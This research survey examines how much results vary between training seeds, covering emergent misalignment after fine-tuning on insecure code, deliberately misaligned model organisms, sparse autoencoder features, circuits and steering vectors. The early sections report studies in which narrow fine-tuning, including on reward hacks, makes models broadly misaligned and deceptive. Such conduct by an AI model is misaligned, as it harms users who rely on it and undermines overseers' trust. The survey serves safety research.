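*Positive numbers mean more misalignment after insecure-code training. Where a p-value is given only as below 0.001, the calculation assumes equal standard errors for both seeds.*

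None of the three models with mixed results shows a significant gap between its seeds. The clearest gap is in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein classify as having no emergent misalignment. Training on insecure code made this model slightly worse with one seed and slightly better with the other, but the p-value for the gap rises to about 0.05 after adjusting for 11 such comparisons. The calculation is approximate because it treats the two seeds' results as independent, although both seeds were tested on the same prompts.

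By the binomial bounds, two positive runs out of two are compatible with an effect that occurs in only 22% of runs, and none out of two with an effect that occurs in 78%. Across the 11 models with two seeds, 7 of 22 results were significant increases in misalignment. If every model had the same 32% chance in each run, about one model would be expected to have two significant increases, five to have one and five to have none. The actual numbers were two, three and six, so the counts alone are weak evidence that some models are more susceptible than others.

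The sizes of the effects are better evidence. DeepSeek-V3.1 had differences of 3.06 and 4.42 points, while five of the six models with no significant increase stayed within 0.4 points of zero with both seeds. A t-interval from DeepSeek-V3.1's two runs alone is too wide to be useful, at −4.9 to 12.4 points. Pooling the spread across all 11 models narrows it to 2.9 to 4.6. Pooling assumes that every model varies equally between runs, which is doubtful because some models' scores are much noisier than others. However, the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1 is large enough that it would still be distinguishable from zero if that assumption were off by a fair amount.

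Results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, also varied between seeds. Training on insecure code significantly reduced truthfulness in four models with both seeds and in five others with only one seed. Qwen3-235B was among the five, even though its misalignment was significant with both seeds.

Schreiber and Goldstein suggest preventing emergent misalignment by stopping training early. They call a checkpoint safe if its misalignment isn't statistically significant. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the last checkpoint that met this criterion was step 8 with both seeds, but for Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A stopping point chosen from one run could therefore be too late for the next. A non-significant difference also doesn't show that a checkpoint is safe, for the same reason that it doesn't prove equivalence.

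### Other models, data and training settings

Emergent misalignment depends strongly on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, alignment scores fell significantly in all 12 models. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists further replications, including in reasoning models and with training on reward hacks (answers that exploit flaws in how a task is scored). Because these experiments use many different recipes, they are strong evidence that narrow training can cause broad misalignment and that the original result was not a fluke of one run. They don't show how often any single recipe has this effect.

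*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations. The increase in deception was especially consistent across models. The uncertainty estimates leave out most of the variation between runs, a limitation stated in the paper. This matters less for broad patterns than for single results, because a model's average over 13 datasets also averages over 13 fine-tuning runs. A surprising result for one model on one dataset could come from an unusual run.

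The same paper found no clear relationship between susceptibility and model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67, due mainly to a few models above 200 billion parameters. In both studies, the sample size for a claim about model size is the number of models, 8 and 13, regardless of how many answers each model gave.

Researchers also deliberately train misaligned models, known as model organisms, to study them. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured misalignment in three of them, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, using 1,344 answers from each. The rates were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% respectively. If we treat the answers as independent, each rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the financial model is clearly more misaligned than the other two. But the pooled answers don't measure variation between runs, so we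 can't tell from them whether financial data generally has a stronger effect. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeated its experiments with three seeds and reports the average. Averaging reduces the noise, but we can't tell from the average alone whether one run accounts for most of the effect.

Differences between training runs can also be noise from the test. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, hoping that some would teach the model the advice without making it broadly misaligned. They measured the largest gap in alignment between any two runs where the more aligned run had also learned the advice better. This gap shrank steadily as they added test questions, and no schedule was clearly better. They varied the schedule and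 not the seed, but their result suggests that the handful of questions common in this field is too few for comparing runs.

Training with more seeds doesn't reveal a flaw that every run shares. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B and then seemed to reverse it with only 40 examples of good advice. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Retraining on the original data with a hundred seeds might have reproduced the recovery every time, because every run would have had the same difference in answer length.

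### From small models to frontier models

Most of this evidence on repeated runs comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. Chang and colleagues stopped at one billion parameters because pretraining larger models several times is expensive. They note that when Madaan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times, each run took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

Small models are enough to prove that identical data and safety training can produce models with different weaknesses, but they are a poor guide to how large the differences are in frontier models. For one data recipe, Chang and colleagues measured how much a new pretraining run lowers the correlation at three model sizes. The drop was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. These figures show no steady trend, and extrapolating them to models hundreds of times larger would be guesswork.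 The drop hardly changed when they replaced the safety data with other public datasets (0.178 against 0.175), which is some evidence that it isn't specific to one dataset. But they left out the reinforcement learning that frontier models receive, which could either reduce the differences or add new ones.

The SDs in percentage points don't carry over between models with very different jailbreak success rates either. A success rate of 25% can easily vary by three or four points between runs, whereas a rate of 1% can't fall by more than one point. The lower rate could still double or triple between runs, though, which might matter more.

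Small models can also lack a behaviour that larger ones show. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, no model below 200 billion parameters was significantly misaligned with both seeds after training on insecure code. Someone who had tested only the smaller models, with any number of seeds, might have dismissed the risk. The absence of a behaviour in small models is therefore weak evidence that large models lack it, but finding it in small models is at least a good reason to test large ones.

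Developers usually can't repeat a frontier pretraining run, but they may be able to repeat the safety training. This would measure only part of the variation. In Chang and colleagues' small models, the safety-training seed accounted for roughly 37% of the variance in average vulnerability within a recipe, and it had almost no effect on which jailbreaks worked. If frontier models behave similarly, repeating only the safety training would make the results look much more stable than they are.

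## Retraining experiments on sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a training seed separate from that of the language model it describes. When only the SAE's seed changes, some features reappear in nearly every new SAE and others almost never do.

### Retraining the SAE or retraining the model

Researchers can retrain the SAE on one fixed model to test whether they get the same features each time. To test whether the training recipe produces models with the same features, they can retrain the model itself and fit an SAE to each version.

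*Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum post by an independent researcher, reports that the activations of models trained from different seeds differ by what looks like a random rotation, so the models must be aligned before their feature directions can be compared. SAEs trained on the same model don't need this alignment. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that two SAEs trained with different seeds on one small model, Pythia-70m, did not learn the same individual features, although their feature spaces were similar overall. The other experiments in this section also keep the model fixed.

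### Matching features across seeds

Each SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates on an input, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it then adds to the reconstruction. If h is the model's activation, zᵢ the strength of feature i and dᵢ its decoder direction, then

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant and most of the strengths are zero for any one input.

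Each training run numbers its features arbitrarily, so researchers have to match features between runs, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A common threshold for a match is 0.7. This is far above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14. But it is a loose standard, because it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

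The simplest way to match features between two SAEs is to pair each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two methods matched almost the same features, and Paulo and Belrose also found that nearly the same share of features matched with either method.

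The definition of a match matters more. Paulo and Belrose match encoder and decoder vectors separately, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same feature at a cosine of at least 0.7. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses no threshold. It averages the cosine over all pairs, and reports about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each input. An average of 0.80 could mean that every feature has a fairly close match, or that 70% have a cosine of 0.95 and the rest only 0.45.

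Average similarity between seeds also needs to be compared with a random baseline, because random dictionaries score above zero. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that with limited compute, reconstruction can seem to have converged while similarity between seeds is still within 1.5% of that baseline.

### How many features match

Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30% for Llama 3 8B comes from SAEs with 131,072 features. For a smaller model, Pythia-160M, 42% of 32,768 features matched between two SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, with only their initial weights differing.

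Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each of the other SAEs, only 0.58⁸ = 1.3% would have had no match in any of them. Some features must therefore be much more reproducible than others.

Many of the unmatched features still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model given that description predicted with 86.5% accuracy where the feature activated. The cosine similarity between this feature and its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

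The share of matches also depends on how the SAE is built and trained. Paulo and Belrose found that the share falls when the SAE has more features or more active features per input, and rises with longer training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a tiny SAE five times and matched nearly all its features. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) matched hardly any, counting two features as a match only if each was the other's nearest neighbour.

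| Model | Features per SAE | Rule for a match (all with a cosine threshold of 0.7) | Share that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B | 15 | One-to-one pairing | 93% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | Nearest decoder direction | about 75% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder agree | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Encoder and decoder agree | 30% |
| Gemma 3 and Llama models | 8 per model dimension | Mutual nearest neighbours | 1 to 4% |

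These studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gaps to any one cause, but too little training can produce very low figures. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million. Only 2% of features strictly matched that SAE's features when training used 5 million activations, and 29% did with 50 million. Reconstruction was already fairly close with 5 million, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the features are reproducible.

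### Ninety-six SAEs on one model

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the activations of GPT-2's layer 7, changing only the initial weights. For each feature in one reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them.

Individual features varied widely around that average. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. Another 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% were in between, though many were close to the threshold for stable features.

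Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the SAE's reconstruction and found that removing stable features damaged it far more than removing unstable ones. They removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for these activating less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones). Removing stable features also did far more damage to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the model's activations.

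Unstable features often respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", whereas stable ones more often respond to phrases and grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions for unstable features and 11% of those for stable features. GPT-5 could classify features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from such descriptions alone.

Across three models, three layers and three dictionary sizes, 32% to 68% of features were stable and 0.5% to 47% were unstable. The proportions also depended on the type of SAE. An older type, which penalises total activation instead of fixing the number of active features, had 81% stable features and only 0.3% unstable ones at similar sparsity. But it explained 83% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

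Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking on artificial data with known features, where TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for the older type. Those TopK SAEs had exactly the right number of features and the right k, which nobody knows for a real language model. We therefore can't assume that the more stable type is also more accurate.

### Does removing a matched feature have the same effect?

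Two features can point the same way but activate on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared the effects of removing each one. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, using two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li then sampled 128 features from each SAE and matched each one to a feature in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

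For each pair, Li subtracted one feature's contribution from the model's activations, recorded the change in the model's output, and did the same for the other feature. The error is

|change from the match − change from the original|² / |change from the original|²

The error is 0 if both changes are identical and 1 if removing the match does nothing. A pair passes if its error is at most 0.25, which is the error when removing the match causes the same change at half the size.

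| Setting | Pairs that pass | Features expected to pass in all four other SAEs if every feature had the same chance | Features that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 0.02% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 3% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 70% | 24% | 58% |

Almost no pairs passed in the controls, which used SAEs with random decoder directions, SAEs trained on artificial noise, or shuffled matches. The true matches therefore carry over to some extent. As in the language models, a feature that works in one other SAE is much more likely to work in the rest.

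The share of pairs that pass depends on the allowed error, but the settings rank in the same order. With a limit of 0.1 instead of 0.25, 7.5% of pairs pass at DINOv2's layer 6 and 61% pass in the half-width setting. With a limit of 0.5, the figures are 16% and 75%.

The usual cosine threshold poorly predicts whether two features have the same effect. At DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed the full test. When Li fitted thresholds to predict which pairs would pass, the best one for decoder directions was 0.96, an angle of only 16 degrees. Comparing what the two features add to the activations was more accurate still, with 23 to 34 wrong predictions among the 2,560 pairs in each setting. At DINOv2's layer 6, this comparison takes about a hundredth of a second per pair, compared with about a second for the full test.

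Li computed the confidence intervals by resampling features while keeping the trained SAEs fixed, so the interval of 9.6 to 14.2% for DINOv2's layer 6 applies only to those five SAEs. The pass rate ranged only from 11 to 15% depending on which SAE the features came from, so new seeds would probably give similar averages. It is unknown whether the same holds for language models.

### Artefacts or alternative descriptions

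Unstable features could be artefacts of SAE training that don't correspond to anything in particular in the model. Their small effect on reconstruction is consistent with this, as is a control in which Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the features were unstable, but many still got high automatic interpretation scores. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

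The other reading is that different SAEs describe the same structure in different ways. Suppose 20 true features all lie in one plane. Two directions are enough to describe any point in that plane, and many pairs would work, so each SAE can learn a different pair. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 20 such features and 80 ordinary ones. The SAEs found the ordinary features with nearly every seed. They also recovered the plane, but the features in it reappeared only about 25% of the time.

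Similarly, in GPT-2, the main directions of one SAE's unstable features account for a second SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions do. However, this shared subspace is large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with roughly 620 for the same number of stable features. It therefore only slightly narrows down where the unstable features lie.

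Longer training doesn't remove the instability either. The share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so these features probably weren't just undertrained. Gerasimov and colleagues also built an SAE from features that had reappeared fairly often and trained it further. Some of its features moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that such directions help with reconstruction.

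The second reading seems better supported, but it doesn't mean one SAE's features can be translated into another's. Li tried to reproduce each feature's contribution with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE. Each setting had 544 to 2,048 pairs with weak cosines, and at most 11 of the combinations for these pairs passed the output test. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their results don't prove every unstable feature arises from a shared subspace.

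Both readings give reason not to treat an unstable feature as a distinct part of the model, but ignoring such features in safety work would be a mistake. Gerasimov and colleagues measured average effects on ordinary text, and a rare feature could have little effect there but matter a lot on the few inputs that trigger a dangerous behaviour.

### A feature that reappears three times out of three

Suppose a researcher finds an interesting feature, trains three more SAEs and finds a match in all three. The exact binomial 95% lower bound on the reappearance rate is 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37, so the feature could still be missing from most SAEs.

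| Further SAEs, all with a match | 95% lower bound on the reappearance rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Three misses out of three are just as inconclusive, since the upper bound is then 63%.

Information about other features can help. In the GPT-2 experiment, 52% of features were stable and the average reappearance rate was about 75%, so between about two-thirds and 86% of the features that reappear in three out of three SAEs would be stable. This is much more encouraging than the bound of 37%, but it only applies to a feature chosen at random from SAEs trained in much the same way. It may not hold for a feature that a researcher picked because it was unusual.

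### Comparing SAE recipes

Seeds also affect which type of SAE appears to be best. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE on SAEBench, a widely used set of tests of SAE quality. A Matryoshka SAE's dictionary contains smaller dictionaries that can each reconstruct the activations alone, and the variants differed only in how many of these each training step used. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and scored nine snapshots per run on 34 metrics.

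Chanin split the variance of each metric into differences between variants, between seeds of one variant, and between snapshots of one run. If the scores were pure noise, differences between variants would account for more than 20% of the variance less than one time in a thousand. Only seven metrics exceeded 20%: four basic measures of reconstruction and dictionary use, two versions of the sae-probes test, and one version of the RAVEL test. Sae-probes measures how well a simple classifier can read concepts from a few features, and RAVEL measures whether editing features changes one attribute without affecting others.

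This bar assumes that all 108 scores per metric are independent, but each run contributes nine of them. Treating each run as one independent observation makes the RAVEL result doubtful. Variants account for 25% of its variance and seeds for 26%. With three runs per variant, seed noise alone would make variants appear to account for about 9% (26/3). The observed 25% is about three times that, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.1. The other six metrics still separate the variants, with p-values of about 0.01 or less.

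For nine of the 34 metrics, a different variant won on each of the three seeds, so a comparison based on a single seed can be misleading. Chanin notes that nine is no more than chance would produce. If winners were random, the three seeds would have three different winners 37.5% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 metrics. The same variant would win on all three seeds for about two metrics, but this happened for nine. The metrics therefore contain some information about the variants, though they overlap too much to count as 34 separate tests.

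Repeating the evaluation can't replace retraining. Chanin scored the same SAE five times on a test of how well a single feature identifies a concept, and the scores averaged 0.72 with a standard deviation of only 0.009. Across the four variants, however, training seeds accounted for 71% of the variance in that test's scores, and the choice of variant for only 5%. Larger differences are easier to detect. In a separate comparison of very different SAEs, the metrics produced much more similar rankings, although Chanin trained each one only once.

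### What one SAE can support

One SAE is enough for a claim about one feature in one model, for example that it activates on requests for malware or that removing it changes the model's answers. A developer can use such a feature as a detector if it works on new inputs, whether or not other SAEs contain it.

Claiming that the feature is a natural unit of the model requires more SAEs, and preferably a test of whether the matching features have the same effect. Song and colleagues suggest that studies that use an SAE without checking its consistency across seeds should state this as a limitation.

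A single SAE is especially poor evidence that a model lacks a concept. If a training method produces an SAE with a deception feature in only 30% of runs, one SAE will miss the feature 70% of the time, and five will all miss it 17% of the time. Even many SAEs can miss a concept that the model represents in a form they can't capture.

Claims about features in general can be more reliable than claims about individual ones. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, under 4% of features matched across seeds, but this share changed in a very similar way for different pairs of seeds as the researchers removed more of the model's weights.

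Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs trained with different seeds, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE of the original size from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Such an SAE is a good starting point for claims about what a model reliably contains, but a search for rare dangerous features should also include the discarded ones.

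## Retraining experiments on circuits and steering vectors

When researchers retrain the language model itself, the same kinds of attention heads tend to appear at about the same point in training, but not always in the same layer. Few individual neurons have a close counterpart in another run, and a steering vector made for one run doesn't work the same way in another. Whether a finding counts as replicated therefore depends on whether the runs have to match in the kinds of heads they contain, the layers those heads are in, their individual neurons, or how they respond to a steering vector.

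### What has to recur

Trott lists five respects in which parts of two models can correspond:

| Axis | What has to match | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Both models have a head that copies earlier text |
| Positional | Its layer, or its relative depth | Both heads are about halfway through the network |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | Both heads form after about two billion tokens |
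| Relational | How it works with other components | Both heads depend on an earlier head that attends to the previous token |
| Configurational | Its geometry | The weights of both heads lie in the same region of weight space |

Trott considers function the only strictly necessary criterion for judging two circuits to be the same. The other criteria add information and make the match more convincing. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, with help from a previous-token head in an earlier layer. According to Trott, induction heads in different models match in function, timing, relations and relative depth.

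Two networks can produce the same output by different steps, so showing that they perform the same function is not enough to support a claim that they use the same algorithm. A claim about exact components requires a still closer match, and it usually makes sense only for one model or for copies fine-tuned from it. For example, a monitoring tool that reads head 2 in layer 3 relies on that exact head, but a claim that a training recipe teaches models to copy requires only that the function recur.

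One objection is that nobody can check whether findings hold across training runs, because developers release only one run of most models. Trott replies that the question matters even if it is hard to study, and that researchers can start with open models such as Pythia and OLMo 2. A study also doesn't need to cover every axis. For example, comparing the positions of heads requires several finished models but no earlier checkpoints. Trott concedes that the problem is worse than the objection suggests, since existing models are not a representative sample of possible models. The reply justifies studying small models, but a finding about one frontier model still doesn't show what its training recipe generally produces.

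### One task, several solutions

Small networks can learn different algorithms for the same arithmetic. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add numbers modulo 59, where counting returns to zero at 59. Some networks place the numbers around a circle and add their angles, like moving the hand of a clock. Others average the positions of the two numbers and read the answer from where the midpoint falls. Both algorithms can be perfectly accurate. Small changes to the settings or initial weights could change which algorithm a network learned, and some networks used several in parallel. This shows that accuracy doesn't determine the algorithm, but it doesn't establish how often the seed alone does.

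Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a wider class of such operations, with four seeds per setting. They concluded that all the networks used one general algorithm, but the mathematical components each network built it from, and the order in which it learned them, varied between seeds. In modular addition, these components are frequencies, meaning how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. Stander and colleagues later described a different algorithm in networks trained on one of the same operations, so a description that seems to fit every run can still be wrong.

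The largest experiment of this kind used several thousand seeds. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained a three-layer network with one attention head per layer. The network read four pairs of tokens, followed by the first token of one of those pairs, and had to predict the second. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so it can use layers 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 1 and 3. After each run, the researchers kept only one of these circuits at a time and named the one with the lowest prediction error the winner.

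The starting strengths of two connections largely determined which circuit won. One connection belongs to the circuit in layers 1 and 2, and the other to the circuit in layers 2 and 3. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to win only when both connections started strong. Musat and colleagues suggest that the circuit in layers 2 and 3 suppresses the third circuit, which would otherwise win. The training curves they plotted for 12 runs seem to fit this account.

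Thousands of runs can map the boundaries between these outcomes in detail, but they don't show how often ordinary training would produce each circuit. The researchers drew the two strengths evenly from a fixed range, set all others to zero and restricted training to seven directions in weight space, whereas ordinary training starts from small random values everywhere. The experiment does show that a circuit's position can depend on initial weights even when its function and algorithm stay the same.

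Musat and colleagues also examined two five-layer networks on a task that requires two such lookups in a row. One network's main circuit used layers 1, 3 and 4, and the other's layers 1, 2 and 3. In each network, four connections matched the textbook account of the task. Alone, these four gave 59% accuracy in the first network and 72% in the second, compared with 94% and 91% for the complete networks. Adding three unexpected connections to the first circuit and one to the second raised accuracy to 92% and 84%. Comparing only the textbook connections would have missed much of what each network does.

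### Neurons and attention heads in language models

Neurons, the single units of a network, rarely have exact counterparts in other training runs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the correlation they got with randomly rotated activations. By this measure, only 1 to 5% of neurons were universal, and these often had a clear meaning, such as responding to a particular letter. The models may still hold the same information, because two runs can spread it over their neurons in different ways. Even a neuron with a counterpart in all four other models could be missing from up to 53% of runs, at 95% confidence.

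Attention patterns are more regular. In the study of 1-back heads, Trott tracked the 36 Pythia models through training and measured the highest share of attention that any head in each model gave to the immediately preceding token. These curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between sizes. In larger models, the share rose earlier and more steeply, and it reached a higher peak.

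The correlations make the agreement in timing look more precise than it is. Any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly, and Trott tested 16 checkpoints per run, with few between steps 512 and 2,000, where the rise occurs. The analysis of what makes two curves similar treats pairs of models as independent observations, although all 630 pairs come from 36 models. The evidence for an effect of size is stronger, with nine runs per size, but four sizes are few for a claim about language models in general. Trott also notes that the study measured where heads attend, not whether this affects the model's predictions.

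Rivière and Trott (2025) tested that effect in *Start Making Sense(s)*, but in only one run per model size. They studied how a model works out the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the standard release of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from the noun to the word before it. They measured how well the model's representations predicted human judgements of whether two uses of a word have related meanings. Disabling the attention of these two heads removed about 21 percentage points more of the model's original score than disabling other heads in the same layer.

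Further tests showed that these heads had a narrower function than resolving ambiguity. In "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads attended mainly to "of" instead of "friendly". A retraining study limited to the original sentences could therefore find the same attention pattern in every run and still misidentify the heads' function.

Rivière and Trott then looked for the pattern in nine other seeds of Pythia-14M. In every seed, attention to the informative word rose most between the neighbouring checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most strongly was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. With a split of four to five, someone who picked two of these models at random would find the head in the same layer 44% of the time, and might conclude that its position was fixed. With three models, the chance of finding it in the same layer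 in all of them falls to 17%.

The researchers didn't repeat the disabling experiment on the nine seeds, so the evidence that these heads matter comes from one run. The evidence across runs covers only attention and timing. Repeating the experiment would take little compute compared with pretraining, because the nine models already exist.

### Steering vectors moved between seeds

A steering vector works as intended in another model only if both models use the same coordinates for their activations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared activations from nine Pythia-70m seeds and calculated the rotation that best aligned the first with each of the other eight. These rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. In the model's 512 dimensions, a random rotation leaves almost any direction nearly perpendicular to its original, with a typical cosine similarity of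 about 0.04. A steering vector moved unchanged to another seed would therefore point in a nearly random direction.

It is less clear how much of the difference between seeds is only a rotation. An SAE trained on one seed failed on the others, but after the rotation it explained 85 to 99% of the variance in their activations. But in McCann's smaller test model, an SAE explained 94 to 98% of the variance even in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, so good reconstruction is weak evidence of shared features. The correlation between features' activations on the same inputs is a more direct test. It rose from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after the rotation, so the rotation seems to explain only part of the difference.

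One of McCann's own results is also hard to reconcile with random rotations. Features from SAEs trained separately on different seeds had an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 before any alignment, compared with about 0.16 expected for random directions. The features may have been this similar because the SAEs started from the same weights and changed little in training.

To test steering, McCann made three vectors from the model trained with the first seed, representing sentiment, a preference between names, and large versus small numbers. Each vector was the difference between the average activations for two classes of 20 sentences. McCann added the vectors unchanged to models trained with other seeds and used KL divergence to measure how much the output probabilities shifted. For every vector and strength tested, the shift was 1.8 to 10 times as large in the other models as in the original.

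McCann calls this "inverted" transfer and says that such vectors act with the opposite sign, but KL divergence doesn't measure the direction of a change. It would be large if a positive vector made the text negative, and also if it made the text incoherent. The result supports the claim that the vectors have a different effect in other seeds, but not that the effect is the opposite one. Adding a random vector of the same length would show whether the disruption is related to sentiment, names or numbers.

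Averaging only 20 sentences per class can make a steering vector noisy. Each average has a twentieth of the variance between sentences, so the difference between two averages has a tenth. If the squared distance between the true class averages is also a tenth of that variance, half of the vector's squared length is noise, and vectors from two separate sets of sentences would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.5. The real figures could be better or worse. This noise hardly weakens the conclusion that unchanged vectors don't transfer properly, because a random rotation would spoil even a perfectly estimated vector. But three concepts, one source seed and 20 sentences per class are too little to estimate how much the effect typically changes, or to show that this happens for every concept.

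McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before using it in another model. This may well help, but McCann's only evidence for it is that unrotated vectors fail. Results from the smaller model, a bracket-matching network, suggest that shared weights matter too. McCann trained five seeds of this network with the same frozen input and output weights. One of three vectors worked about equally well in the other seeds, another needed about four times the strength, and the third was disruptive.

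For a claim about a training recipe, testing the method for building a steering vector is usually more useful than testing one particular vector. A researcher can use the same sentences to build a new vector for each training run and check whether it changes the behaviour in the intended direction. That would show whether the recipe produces models that can be steered this way, even if every run needs its own vector.

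### Different circuits in one fixed model

Circuits also vary when the model stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three standard language tasks. They repeated each search on 100 resampled sets of prompts and compared the results with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, so two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14.

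With new prompts from the same source, the average was 0.79, or about 18 shared connections out of 20. New prompts are closer to what a second research team would use, so the resampling figure may exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average is at least 0.8 over 100 or more resamples.

Changing the search settings had a larger effect. On a task that involves completing a year with a later one, two versions of the search found circuits of 28 and 10 connections in the same Llama model. The circuits shared only three connections, although each one's output differed from the full model's on about 20% of prompts. On a task that involves choosing the right name, circuits of six and nine connections shared only one. But every circuit for that task differed from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the low overlap is weak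 evidence about the model's real mechanism.

The instability has several causes. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of changing one connection varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce this error to about 5% of the mean. Researchers normally use faster approximations, whose standard deviations often exceed the mean. They then apply a cut-off to the scores, so a small difference in score can add a connection to the circuit or remove it. Much of the variation could therefore come from a few borderline connections, a possibility Méloux and colleagues say they can't rule out.

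Circuits with different connections can also do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models. They ran the search three times per model on each of five groups of tokens, four ranging from rare to common and one mixed. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, which might suggest that the models use a separate mechanism for rare tokens.

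The evidence instead suggests that the models use largely the same connections for different groups of tokens. Connections found with only one group also helped with the others. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between groups also indicated that the activations were interchangeable. To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. The tests correctly distinguished the two rules in six networks where the researchers had first confirmed that the rules used different components.

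This supports a claim of near-equivalence for one task. The test could reliably detect an advantage for a group's own circuit only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The result also doesn't show that any two circuits for a task are interchangeable. For example, the Llama circuits for choosing a name barely reproduced the model's behaviour.

The way researchers test a circuit can hide such failures. In many studies, the test keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points. Two circuits can therefore both seem to work because the test restores connections that neither contains.

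### Separating search noise from differences between runs

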